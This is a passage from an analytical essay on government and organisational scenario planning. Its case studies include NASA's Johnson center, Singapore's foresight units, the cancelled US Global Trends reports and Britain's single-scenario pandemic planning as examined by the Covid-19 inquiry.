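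The team wrote three scenarios, each emphasising a different role for Johnson. In one it mainly managed programmes, in another it excelled at operations, and in the third it became an "integrator" that linked NASA with companies and other countries' space agencies. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and preferred to assume that Johnson would keep dominating human spaceflight. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the outward-looking scenarios and wrote their own, which were again about destinations.

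González and Heracleous attribute the rejection partly to availability, anchoring and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a familiar case). The leaders did have some evidence for their view. By 2006 only governments had put people into orbit, and the one private craft to carry anyone into space, SpaceShipOne, had made three short suborbital flights. But a Potomac Institute study from the late 1990s had reported that the White House, Congress and NASA had all expressed support for commercial human spaceflight, and in 1984 Congress had made commercial use of space part of NASA's job.

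After the retreat, people at Johnson increasingly talked about the integrator role and picked up the vocabulary of the scenarios. The center later formed alliances and industry partnerships and appointed a chief technologist. NASA (2023) recommends foresight to challenge assumptions about the future.

The NASA study is an autoethnography, which uses a researcher's own experience of a group as evidence. Its lead researcher had spent more than three decades at NASA and could report conversations that were never written down, but was looking back after twenty years and knew that commercial spaceflight had succeeded. Scoblic's study also looks back, but the Coast Guard wrote its strategies in 1999 and reviewed them in 2002, so later events had less influence on that record.

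### What commercial spaceflight went on to do

In August 2006, NASA agreed to help two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, develop craft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. An office at Johnson managed the agreements. SpaceX's capsule reached the station in 2012. Two years later NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts, and SpaceX first did so in May 2020, fifteen years into the twenty-year period the director had asked about.

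The plan to return to the Moon fared worse. President George W. Bush had set that goal for NASA in 2004, but his successor cancelled the programme, Constellation, in 2010. The space shuttle retired the following year, and until 2020 American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian rockets.

So the leaders were wrong about commercial human spaceflight, which the team they overruled had taken seriously. This does not show that the scenarios caused Johnson's later partnerships, because NASA headquarters decided to fund the companies, and Johnson would have had to work with them whatever happened at its retreat. The scenarios may have helped by giving people a respectable name for their new role.

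The doubters had a point about the difficulty. The companies relied on NASA's money and expertise, and when Boeing's capsule finally carried astronauts to the station in 2024, NASA brought it home without them. A plan that expected private companies to replace NASA quickly would also have failed. The scenario in which Johnson coordinated the work of others came closer to what happened.

### Why the two agencies responded differently

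Two agencies are too few to show which of their differences mattered most, but past success is a strong candidate. Johnson was famous for running human spaceflight, and its leaders were hearing that others might take over part of it. The Coast Guard had often taken on new jobs, such as the lifeboat stations in 1915 and the lighthouses in 1939, and a scenario about terrorism gave it another without requiring it to concede anything to a rival. When a scenario's implications conflicted with an established plan, as with Deepwater, the Coast Guard was no more flexible than Johnson.

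The agencies also differed in who wrote the scenarios. The Johnson team's distance from the leadership probably helped it imagine a future that the leaders found unrealistic, but it also let the leaders treat the scenarios as someone else's. Coast Guard leaders helped choose their scenarios and worked within them during workshops, which made the results easier to accept. Involving leaders this way may also make scenarios tamer, as the long interviews at Shell may have done. Air Force officials, who used four scenarios with generals, told the same interviewers that theirs had not been radical enough to jolt the service.

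Both efforts had a senior sponsor, so rank alone does not explain the outcome. Johnson's director asked for a new outlook, but the other leaders could still vote it down at the retreat. Evergreen's sponsors gave it a regular place in the handover between Commandants. This kept it from losing support the way a futures group at the FBI did when its mid-level backers moved on. Schoemaker and Phadnis similarly advise companies to link scenario planning to their other processes if they want it to last.

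Repetition may matter more than a comparison of the two famous episodes suggests, because the Coast Guard's first round, Long View, did little better on its own than Johnson's scenarios. It was a stimulating exercise that produced some good ideas, but in 2000 the service was carrying on much as before. The Coast Guard tried again, and its senior leaders accepted the third round in 2008, ten years after the first began.

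## National foresight units in Singapore and the United States

The US Coast Guard protected its scenario programme by tying it to the appointment of each new Commandant. Singapore built scenario planning into its whole civil service and has kept it there for more than thirty years. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered the closure of the United States' two small national offices that studied the long term, one serving the intelligence agencies and one inside the Pentagon.

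### Singapore adopts Shell's method

In the 1980s Peter Ho, then a deputy secretary in Singapore's Ministry of Defence, wrote a paper suggesting that the government try Shell's method of scenario planning. The ministry was a natural place to start because it already had to look 10 to 15 years ahead when buying military equipment. The wider government began experimenting with scenarios in 1991 and approved them for long-term policy in 1993. Officials spent time with Shell's planners in London, and Singapore joined the Global Business Network, a consultancy whose other members were all companies. Most of this history comes from *Conversations for the Future* (2011), by Singapore's Public Service Division, with an introduction by Ho, who had by then retired as head of the civil service.

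In 1995 the government moved the work to a new Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office. While preparing the first national scenarios, published in 1997, its staff noticed that leaders followed geopolitics and economics closely but paid less attention to national identity and community ties. They wrote two scenarios around that gap. In "Hotel Singapore" the country is rich and cosmopolitan, but few people feel attached to it and citizens behave like guests on a short stay. In "A Home Divided" people identify strongly with their own communities and only weakly with the nation. Hotel Singapore was an awkward story to tell a government proud of its economic record, because the economy does well in it and growth figures alone would not reveal the problem.

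Singapore's government also gave ministries a reason to read the scenarios. From 1997, they had to review their strategies against the scenarios. After 2003, the scenario office, renamed the Strategic Policy Office, worked with the finance ministry to link long-term planning to the budget. The US Coast Guard's first round of scenario planning had no such link.

A national exercise took about two years, and the office ran one every three to five years. A team from several agencies studied the forces at work, interviewed ministers, senior officials and some outsiders, and showed drafts to the leaders for comment. According to the official history, one purpose was to give government leaders "a common understanding of the future". Wack wanted nearly the opposite at Shell. An exercise can replace an unexamined consensus with a better one, but when the leaders supply the raw material, comment on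 the drafts and then agree on the result, an unwelcome future may be left out at any of these stages.

### The shocks the scenarios missed

The Asian financial crisis broke out in the same year as the first national scenarios. The attacks of September 2001 followed, then the arrest of Jemaah Islamiah militants in 2002 and the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. The scenarios had anticipated none of these events, and Ho wrote that the succession of shocks gave him "an uneasy feeling about the methodology".

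The official history attributes this failure to the slow two-year cycle, which left little room for updates, and to planners' habit of extrapolating from forces they could already see. The second fault is surprising because Wack promoted scenarios on the grounds that extrapolation fails at turning points. Either the method handles sudden breaks less well than Shell's planners believed, or Singapore's version had become more like forecasting. It would be unfair to expect any scenario to specify SARS, just as Shell's did not specify the 1973 war. A better test is whether Singapore's hospitals and borders were ready for some epidemic, and its officials say the country learned that readiness from SARS.

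In 2004 Singapore's government launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, a set of computer tools that search large amounts of material for "weak signals", the faint early signs of a coming shock. Its designers drew on an American defence project that aimed to connect huge numbers of databases. They expected officials to still be surprised, and hoped only to make the shocks rarer and smaller. Scanning can run continuously, unlike a two-year scenario exercise, but somebody still has to recognise the signals. A report of unusual pneumonia in a foreign city means little to an official who has never thought through what a closed border would do to Singapore, so officials needed something like scenarios to interpret what the system found.

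A parallel effort to list the government's risks first produced what some senior decision makers called an incomprehensible "spaghetti bowl" of connected problems. Later versions included only risks that could threaten national survival or interests.

The Centre for Strategic Futures, a think-tank in Singapore's Prime Minister's Office, has combined work on scenarios, scanning and risk since 2009. One of its official tasks is to "challenge conformist thinking". A history of the centre describes it as "tolerated but not embraced" by the rest of government, a phrase taken from Shell's scenario team, and considers this the right balance. In one project, staff collect issues that are not yet urgent, and senior officials rank them by impact, likelihood and how unprepared public agencies would be. Asking officials to rate their own unpreparedness is a good way to look for blind spots, but they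 are unlikely to rank an issue highly if they all find it absurd, so the centre keeps watching some of the issues that rank low.

The Centre for Strategic Futures moved to a new Strategy Group in 2015, according to its *Who We Are*. The group coordinates planning across ministries. Several ministries now have their own futures teams. *The Future of Futures*, from Singapore's Civil Service College, contrasts this with the earlier period, when one central office used one method.

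### What the scenarios changed in Singapore

Procedures clearly changed, since ministries had to respond to the scenarios and the budget took account of them. Teams from several agencies also followed up issues the scenarios had helped identify, including economic regulation, middle-income workers and the young. The official account of these teams lists their subjects but does not trace any policy to a particular scenario. Nearly all the evidence comes from the units themselves, which have an interest in looking useful.

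Singapore's foresight practitioners have also been unusually frank, and their admissions are more useful evidence than their praise. The history credits the country's aggressive response to the 2009 swine flu to its experience of SARS, and says the response would have been weaker without it. Scenarios are supposed to prepare governments in the same way with less harm than a real epidemic. The history calls crises "an expensive way" to correct a government's biases, and admits that governments sometimes learn the wrong lesson from them. It also raises the question of whether officials would have taken precautions if their scenarios had included the 2008 financial crisis, since hedging is expensive and no single country can fully protect itself.

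In 1997 the planners built the Hotel Singapore scenario around social questions because leaders neglected them. At a workshop for senior decision makers in May 2010, several participants said they had gained new insights, particularly into social questions and values, which policymakers had not always put first. Thirteen years of national scenarios had evidently not made policymakers consider these questions routinely. By 2011 the official history listed "tensions due to an influx of foreigners" among the country's challenges. The 1997 scenario had identified a real weakness, but the warning was not enough to remove it, although nobody can say how much worse the tensions would have been without the warning.

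The planners misjudged the energy outlook. Their 2011 issues list included an energy crisis, and a card from one workshop imagined a Singapore that had lost its place as a regional hub partly because of soaring oil prices. Soon people were talking about shale gas and cheap energy instead. The centre admitted in *Foresight 2014* (2014) that its assessment of a few years earlier looked easy to criticise, but it argued that the lesson was to prepare for many futures rather than to get better at short- and medium-term assessments. That conclusion is a little convenient, because a unit that never scores its judgements can't find out whether they lean in one direction. Singapore could have prepared for many futures while also working to improve its assessments.

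Outsiders have added little independent evidence. *The 30-Year History of Singapore's Foresight Planning*, from National Taiwan University's Risk Society and Policy Research Center, relies on government publications for its account of the system's origins. It also repeats a former civil service head's view that long-term planning turned a colonial trading post into a metropolis, but Singapore launched its industrialisation drive in the 1960s, about twenty years before anyone there wrote a scenario. The OECD's *The Centre for Strategic Futures in Singapore* describes the centre as a clear example of how to put anticipation at the core of government. This is a fair description of the centre's place in government, but it doesn't show what the government would have done without it.

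### How Global Trends was made

From 1997, the US National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, released a public report called *Global Trends* about every four years, around the start of a presidential term. Each edition looked roughly 15 to 20 years ahead.

The *Global Trends* reports contained few secrets because hardly any secret information helps an analyst look more than a year or so ahead, according to Treverton (2021, *Global Trends*), who chaired the National Intelligence Council in President Obama's second term. He says the staff had to go out and talk to people instead. For the 2021 edition, they consulted people at ten or more universities, paid outside firms for research and help with scenarios, and visited a public school in Washington (National Intelligence Council, *GT2040 Acknowledgements*). In 2005, the council had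 asked the analyst Mathew Burrows to set up a dedicated staff for this work, the Long Range Analysis Unit, which later became the Strategic Futures Group (Stimson Center, *Mathew Burrows*).

Going outside was partly a remedy for the usual process at intelligence agencies, in which analysts circulate drafts until their agencies agree on the wording. An essay in the online foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft argues that this process catches factual errors but is a poor way to foresee sudden breaks or overcome confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that fits an existing view.

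The US National Intelligence Council presented *Global Trends 2030: Alternative Worlds* (2012) as a framework for thinking about possible futures and said it was not making predictions. But the series mixed scenarios with plain statements about what would happen that people could check.

### Testing the reports against events

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the forecasting expert Philip Tetlock reviewed the early editions in 2012. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) describes one success, the 1997 report's prediction that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. The prediction came true because the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, which makes it questionable evidence of foresight, since the forecaster's own government brought about the event.

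The worst miss was in *Global Trends 2015*, published in January 2001. The Washington Times (2012) found that the report expected terrorists to keep attacking American military and diplomatic sites abroad, but mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor an attack on American soil. Horowitz told the newspaper that people inside and outside the agencies had noticed the growing threat but lacked the imagination to take it further. The Coast Guard's Long View scenarios had shown that imagining such a threat was possible at the time.

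The record is much better on pandemics. *Global Trends 2025*, published in November 2008, warned that a new, highly contagious respiratory illness could cause a global pandemic, and that it might begin in parts of China or Southeast Asia. Covid-19 appeared in China eleven years later. The United States was still short of tests and masks in early 2020, so a correct public warning from its own intelligence service had not led to enough preparation. The warning made officials aware of the possibility, but its influence can't be traced any further.

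The council did something that few foresight units have done and paid academics to look for faults in its first four reports. The National Intelligence Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works* lists what they found:

- The reports assumed that the United States would stay at the centre of world affairs, and gave readers little help in thinking about its decline or a decisive return to strength.
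- They had the directions right, with China rising and Russia falling, but China rose faster than they expected. The reviewers concluded that the council tended to underestimate the speed of change.
- They paid too little attention to crises, and even the word "trends" in the title suggested continuity.

The assumption about American power is a good example of a ghost scenario. American officials wrote the reports for American officials, so neither the writers nor the readers were likely to notice it. The error about speed was in the same direction as the recent errors about AI, and in the opposite direction from those in Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000.

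The reviewers thought the strong language about shocks in *Global Trends 2025* came close to abandoning the emphasis on continuity. The report appeared two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The staff must have drafted much of it earlier, so the financial crisis may not explain the change. If it does, the pattern would match Singapore's, where officials took pandemics more seriously after living through one.

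Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the council to give explicit, testable probabilities, according to Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a blog post on their article. They acknowledged that this was hard, since most experts do only slightly better than chance even five years out. In a passage quoted by the blog Giddy Minds (2012), they also defended the exercise for connecting intelligence analysts with outsiders and making policymakers step back from daily business.

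That benefit depends on policymakers reading the reports, and there is little evidence about how they used them. Defenders say that the series informed planning for decades, but they do not name a specific plan that it informed. James Wirtz and Roger George, who examined *Global Trends 2025* in "Assessing Futures Intelligence" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 2022), noted that scholars and practitioners had spent relatively little time working out why such forecasts succeed or fail.

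The closest evidence comes from a wider comparison, Meyer's *Why intelligence based foresight has lacked impact*, which argues that decision makers' willingness to use a warning matters more than its quality. In 1990, American intelligence correctly assessed that Yugoslavia would break up, and in 2009 a European Union intelligence unit imagined something like the Arab uprisings. The lack of response to such warnings looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Meyer also lists many cases in which agencies missed or badly underestimated change, and an official who received all these papers could not have known which to believe.

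### The closures of 2025

In April 2025 the council produced an assessment that contradicted President Trump's claim that the Venezuelan government controlled the gang Tren de Aragua. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told officials that the assessment needed "some rewriting" so that nobody could use it against her or the president.

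On 20 August 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) announced that it would shrink by more than 40%. The cuts abolished the Strategic Futures Group, and ODNI's director, Tulsi Gabbard, also cancelled the 2025 edition of *Global Trends*, which the staff had already drafted. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* justifies these decisions by claiming that the "deep state" used the group to push a partisan agenda, and that the draft broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

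Breaking professional standards and contradicting a president's priorities are separate complaints. A director would be right to hold back a draft that broke professional standards, for instance by concealing uncertainty. But the fact sheet gives no example from the draft, so outsiders cannot judge whether it did. Contradicting a president's priorities breaks no analytic standard, and a report about the next twenty years that could never contradict them would be of little use to the president.

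Former officials told the New York Times that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, wrote in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that almost nothing else the agencies produce is as detached from current policy debates as these reports, and that they identify possible problems without recommending solutions.

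Pillar is right about the format, but it gives less protection than he assumes. If the president denies that a problem exists, including it is a political act. The administration also had some reason to be suspicious, because the staff had done much of the work under the previous president.

Gabbard left in May 2026, and Defense Priorities' *Tulsi Gabbard Takes the Exit Ramp* (2026) quotes an expert who thought her tenure had shown how easily the office could become politicised. A later director would need to hire a new team and wait months for a report. The agencies still publish the yearly threat report that Congress requires. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a section on AI, but it concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year", and the sharpest disagreements about AI concern later years.

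Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had already ordered the abolition of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which had studied long-term military competition since 1973. He gave the order on 13 March 2025 and asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with his priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025). The Pentagon said the decision would focus its resources on the most pressing threats. Fox News (2025) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, welcomed the saving of more than $20 million a year, and that Republicans had complained that the office paid for projects outside its mission.

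CNAS (2025) defended the Office of Net Assessment as a source of "often contrarian" analysis from about a dozen people, and said it had foreseen China's military challenge decades in advance. Neither side published a review like the one the National Intelligence Council had commissioned of itself, so the claims of waste and of foresight both rest largely on assertion. In July, the Department of Defense (2026) listed Net Assessment among its "Former and Disestablished Positions", though similar work may continue under another name.

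### A Dutch diagnosis

A government can also keep its foresight units and still plan on one future. In the report *Out of Sight*, the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent Dutch advisory body, examined how Dutch officials study the future. WRR's *Exploring futures for policymaking* (2010) summarises the finding that policymakers rely too readily on one kind of study, which assumes a future without surprises.

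One scenario can become the default even if nobody suppresses the others. The council in the port town could hold an excellent workshop on its four scenarios, but the finance officer would still need one pupil number for next year's budget. The number from Yard Town, where present trends continue, would be the easiest to defend. It would go into the budget, then the staffing plan and the bus contracts, and within a year Quiet Town would appear only in an appendix.

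The Dutch council's 2010 report repeated a recommendation from its *Government and Future Research* (1988) to pay closer attention to alternative developments. The repetition suggests that officials had not taken much of the advice, although the same council, with the same preferences, made both judgments. The 2010 report did reach civil servants quickly. A practical guide for them, *Toekomsten en zo* (2011), summarized it and discussed the strained relationship between policy and work on the future.

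WRR (2010) also found that Dutch studies neglected values. It recommended that planners set out different policy choices and say how desirable each would be, and for whom. This would reveal hidden preferences and so answer part of the complaint against *Global Trends*, but it would also have given Gabbard's team much more to object to.

### Close to power, and free to contradict it

Singapore's own Public Service Division has written that a planner who presents a radically different future risks being "branded as subversive or lacking a sense of reality", and so has a reason to make the scenarios more palatable. Softened scenarios then give the organisation less reason to prepare for anything uncomfortable. The division's history cites Peter Schwartz, a veteran of Shell's scenario team, who thought the planner should be a court jester, free to say ridiculous things. But that freedom depends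 on the tolerance of those in charge, and the centre's advisory board consists of senior civil servants.

The centre has never faced a change of ruling party, because the People's Action Party has governed Singapore continuously since before independence. Ho, its senior adviser, once headed the civil service. These conditions explain much of the centre's longevity, so its survival is poor evidence that it contradicts the government on anything the government cares about. Hotel Singapore is the best sign that it sometimes can do so.

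A new US administration inherits the previous one's analysts. *Global Trends* reached new presidents early, as Evergreen's reports reach new Commandants. In 2025, this meant that a president received a draft begun under his predecessor by writers he distrusted. Unlike a new Commandant, an incoming president has not risen through the same organisation as the writers.

Distance from government can also make advice easier to ignore. The Dutch council could tell the government the same unwelcome thing twice, but the government could still carry on as before. The Office of Net Assessment came closest to having both access and independence, and it kept them for 52 years under defence secretaries of both parties. This depended on each secretary choosing to tolerate the office, and one memo from a secretary who did not was enough to end the arrangement.

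## British pandemic planning and its single scenario

The Dutch council found that officials fall back on one future even when they could study several. British officials did the same with pandemics, although they wrote a scenario for every major risk and told readers not to treat it as a prediction. In 2020 the country's only national pandemic strategy assumed one disease, influenza, and one course for it.

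The evidence is better than for most scenario exercises because much of it comes from official documents and sworn testimony, both of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry can compel. The inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, called 68 witnesses on the country's preparedness. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

### How influenza became the scenario

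From 2005 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of Britain's Cabinet Office, assessed the main emergencies the country might face. It could not describe every version of each emergency, so it grouped similar risks and chose a challenging but plausible "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each group. The scenario's consequences had to represent those of the whole group, and it had to be likely enough to include, which in 2014 and 2016 meant at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. Officials reasoned that if the country had the resources to handle this scenario, it could adapt them to the others in the group.

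The health department designed two scenarios for infectious disease. In one, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill. In the other, a newly emerging disease made a few thousand people ill.

| Risk assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from an emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Influenza was a sensible first choice. It had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, from which officials estimated a 3% chance of another in any year, and Hallett accepts that it remains the greatest pandemic risk. The second scenario was weaker. In 2013 an expert committee advised the department that an outbreak like the SARS epidemic of 2002–03 was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department based the scenario on SARS alone and left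 out the committee's uncertainty about larger outbreaks.

The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about what the government would do. The influenza figures left out all countermeasures, because their effect would depend on the virus. The emerging-disease figures assumed that basic contact tracing, in which a small team finds the people a patient might have infected, would end the outbreak. Neither scenario covered a disease that would sweep the country unless the government made an enormous effort to prevent it.

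Covid-19 was such a disease. By June 2023, even after lockdowns and vaccines, official figures put UK deaths involving it at more than 225,000. That was over a thousand times the 2019 figure for an emerging disease and a little over a quarter of the figure for influenza.

### What the 2011 strategy took from it

The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, published in 2011, used the same severe case. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment. For a population of 67 million, this gives 837,500 deaths.

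The strategy aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as fifteen weeks, treating them mainly as a workload. It described containing a new virus abroad or on arrival as almost certainly impossible. The government would therefore encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives, and the strategy did not consider a lockdown.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that assuming nobody could stop the spread did more damage than choosing influenza as the scenario. He had been in office for 18 months without changing the strategy, so he had a reason to blame the doctrine he inherited, but his point is still a good one. A plan to suppress influenza would have needed mass testing, contact tracing and isolation, which would also have helped against a coronavirus. A coronavirus scenario that made the same assumption would have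 added little.

People had seen the danger of relying on one scenario. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, warned in 2010 that readers might take the reasonable worst case for a prediction. The strategy called for plans that would suit a wide range of scenarios. Officials came to describe it as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but nobody tested it against a different disease at pandemic scale. Officials noted in 2018 and again in 2019 that the strategy needed a "refresh", meaning a minor update, but they had not finished it when Covid-19 arrived.

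### Two exercises in 2016

Officials did rehearse a coronavirus outbreak. In January 2016 Davies (2016), then England's chief medical officer, invited health officials to a one-day tabletop exercise. It was prompted by South Korea's outbreak the year before of MERS, a coronavirus disease that has killed about a third of its known patients. Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) lists finding gaps in the planning as one of the exercise's purposes.

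The exercise began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people and discussed putting people in hotels and whether isolation should be compulsory. They agreed on 12 actions, including a MERS test with a plan to scale it up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary self-isolation.

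The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Its most senior official told the inquiry that it had completed some of them only partly, and it never produced the briefing paper or the quarantine plan. In response to a later freedom-of-information request about each of the 12 actions, UKHSA (2023), which took over Public Health England's health protection work, said it held only part of the information. The exercise presented officials with a different scenario, but by the government's own account, the ministers who would have had to fund preparations for it first received a copy of the Alice report in December 2020.

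Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people, from ministries to prisons, spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The designers set it in the pandemic's seventh week, too late to practise stopping the virus. Participants drew 22 detailed lessons, many of them about the lack of spare capacity in hospitals, social care and the handling of the dead. The main finding was that British plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

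Cygnus changed at least one decision. Officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country because they thought this would save more lives overall. Hunt refused, and officials wrote new protocols for making such choices. People can discuss a rule like that for years without seeing what is wrong with it until someone has to give the order.

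Officials made less progress on the larger lessons. In February 2017 a committee of ministers under the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed pandemic influenza. They agreed that planners should use scenarios for the different forms a pandemic might take. They also wanted officials to consider keeping non-essential workers at home and to look at more radical ways of slowing transmission. Hallett found that a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then wrote a work plan that omitted all three ideas. The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, as the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board completed a draft bill and some of its work on managing excess deaths, but 14 of the 22 lessons remained incomplete in June 2020.

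Three years before Covid-19, ministers asked for more than one scenario, at least for influenza. The request appeared in the minutes of one meeting but not in the work plan of another.

### Groupthink and narrow advice

Hallett rejected the argument, put to the inquiry by several government departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. She wrote that a pandemic-scale coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, and that leaving it out of the risk assessments was a fundamental error. But she accepted that nobody could reasonably expect full preparation for an unknown disease on that scale.

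She attributes the error partly to how the government asked for advice. The main committee on new respiratory viruses answered questions that the health department set. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee, said that these tasks filled its agendas and left no time for the unexpected, including viruses other than influenza. The chair of the vaccines committee could not recall the department ever asking it about other pandemics. Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired the respiratory virus committee, defended the arrangement, saying that such a committee exists to answer its brief. Most of the advisers were biomedical scientists, so nobody gave ministers a comparable account of what a pandemic or a lockdown might do to schools and the economy.

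The rest of her explanation is groupthink, a group's tendency to settle on one view and stop questioning it. Nine witnesses and a professional institute attributed at least part of the failure to it, including the former prime minister David Cameron and his colleagues George Osborne and Oliver Letwin. Jenny Harries, then head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert on the history of public health, rejected the idea.

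Groupthink is a convenient diagnosis for people who held office because it spreads the blame. Hallett herself calls it a description of an outcome, which still needs explaining. The documents suggest a more ordinary failure, in which many people had considered other scenarios but nobody had the job, staff and money to prepare for them. The expert committee had flagged the uncertainty in 2013, Davies had commissioned Alice, and ministers in 2017 had asked for several scenarios. Kirchhelle told the inquiry that the system's weaknesses were well known and that officials did not act on the warnings.

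### The inquiry's remedy

Hallett recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk. She said they should also consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to handle its consequences, and study how one crisis can set off another. She called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and for "red teams" of outsiders to challenge official plans.

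Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, objected that it lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemics. The objection is serious, since the government had not finished preparing for one. The best reply came from Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, who said that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every disease but that some capabilities are useful in most outbreaks. Laboratories that can expand quickly are an example. Planners can use several scenarios to find such capabilities without writing a full plan for each, much as the council in the port town found that buying land made sense in all four of its scenarios.

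Hallett is less convincing on probability. She agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the risk assessments in 2021, that planners should give less weight to how likely an event is. But a government that ignores likelihood cannot decide how much to spend. The pandemic is expected to cost the British government more than £376 billion. If better preparation would have saved a tenth of this, and a pandemic this expensive has a 1% chance of starting in any year, preparation would be worth up to £376 million a year, before counting any lives. With a 0.1% chance, it would be worth up to £38 million. From 2009 to January 2020, the health department committed about £380,000 a year to research projects designed to start as soon as a pandemic did. This was only one item in the budget, but the calculation, which depends on a probability, supports Hallett's call to spend more.

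### What the government has done since

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) replied that it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations. Its 2022 risk assessment had already included more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, and officials now update the assessment several times a year. They have also written plans for individual catastrophic risks, with triggers to show when a crisis might be reaching that level, and they scheduled a pandemic exercise for 2025. But the government refused to abolish the system in which one department leads on each risk.

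Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* says the government agreed that planning should not rest "in isolation" on a single scenario. That wording would still allow the reasonable worst case to remain the main scenario. By July 2025, the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) marked the recommendation on simpler committees as closed, but not the one on risk assessment. In its later reply to the inquiry's second report, the government promised to track its commitments on a dashboard.

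Procedures have therefore changed, but it is hard for people outside government to tell whether a department with three pandemic scenarios still budgets for only one. The Government Office for Science publishes its scenario sets, including the one on AI, but the full national risk assessment is classified.

### Would a second scenario have helped?

Testing is the example that best supports the inquiry's argument. Public Health England never planned for more than a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease, and its chief executive said it had taken no steps before Covid-19 to expand laboratory capacity. In a scenario with millions of infections and no vaccine or proven drug, planners would have had to rely on testing and isolation, and so to ask how many tests the laboratories could run.

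But the participants in Alice had already called for a test that could be scaled up. Hallett could answer that their advice carried little weight because the national assessment estimated that such an outbreak would involve about 2,000 cases. Influenza, though, ranked highest in the assessment, and most of the lessons from Cygnus had still not been fully implemented. A second scenario would have strengthened the case for funding mass testing, but it would have competed for the same overstretched staff.

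A coronavirus scenario would probably have changed stockpiles less. The influenza scenario was more severe than Covid-19 turned out to be, so planners already had reason to store plenty of protective equipment. The health department's top official said the country never ran out nationally but some places had shortages, and Hancock described difficulty getting supplies out of storage quickly. A coronavirus scenario might have changed the mix of supplies, since influenza drugs and vaccines do not work against coronaviruses, but it would not have got supplies out of storage faster.

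The effect on borders is harder to judge. Public Health England reviewed health services at ports in 2017, and in November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme that included emergency plans and quarantine facilities. Covid-19 arrived before the programme was finished. The UK government is responsible for the border, but it shares responsibility for health measures there with the devolved governments, which Hancock said caused confusion. A scenario that required mass quarantine might have forced officials to settle who could order it. Ministers would still have had to decide to use the power, at great cost, when few people were ill.

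Mark Sedwill, the former head of the civil service, testified that the government was slow to act because it focused on how likely the reasonable worst case was and too little on what would probably happen. NEN's *COVID verdict* reports that Hallett's second report, in November 2025, described the response as often "too little, too late" and found that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what the governments did and failed to do. Better scenarios would have given ministers more options in February 2020, but ministers might still not have chosen one in time.

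### The comparison with South Korea

After MERS, South Korea prepared for another coronavirus by creating spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly. In January 2020 it detected Covid-19 cases and isolated carriers quickly. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also scaled up testing, required exposed people to quarantine and restricted international travel early. Hallett argues that both countries believed they could halt a virus, whereas British planners assumed they could not.

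The comparison supports preparing for a coronavirus, but it is weak evidence for scenario planning, because both countries learned from real outbreaks. MERS infected 186 people in South Korea in 2015 and killed 36. The UK had one confirmed case of SARS, and Public Health England's *Disease detectives* (2019) counts five confirmed cases of MERS in England between 2012 and 2019. A South Korean minister asking for isolation beds could cite a recent disaster, while a British minister would have had to cite a tabletop exercise. Britain also prepared for what it had experienced. After treating three Ebola patients, it set up a programme for dangerous infections that included eight specialist beds for airborne diseases.

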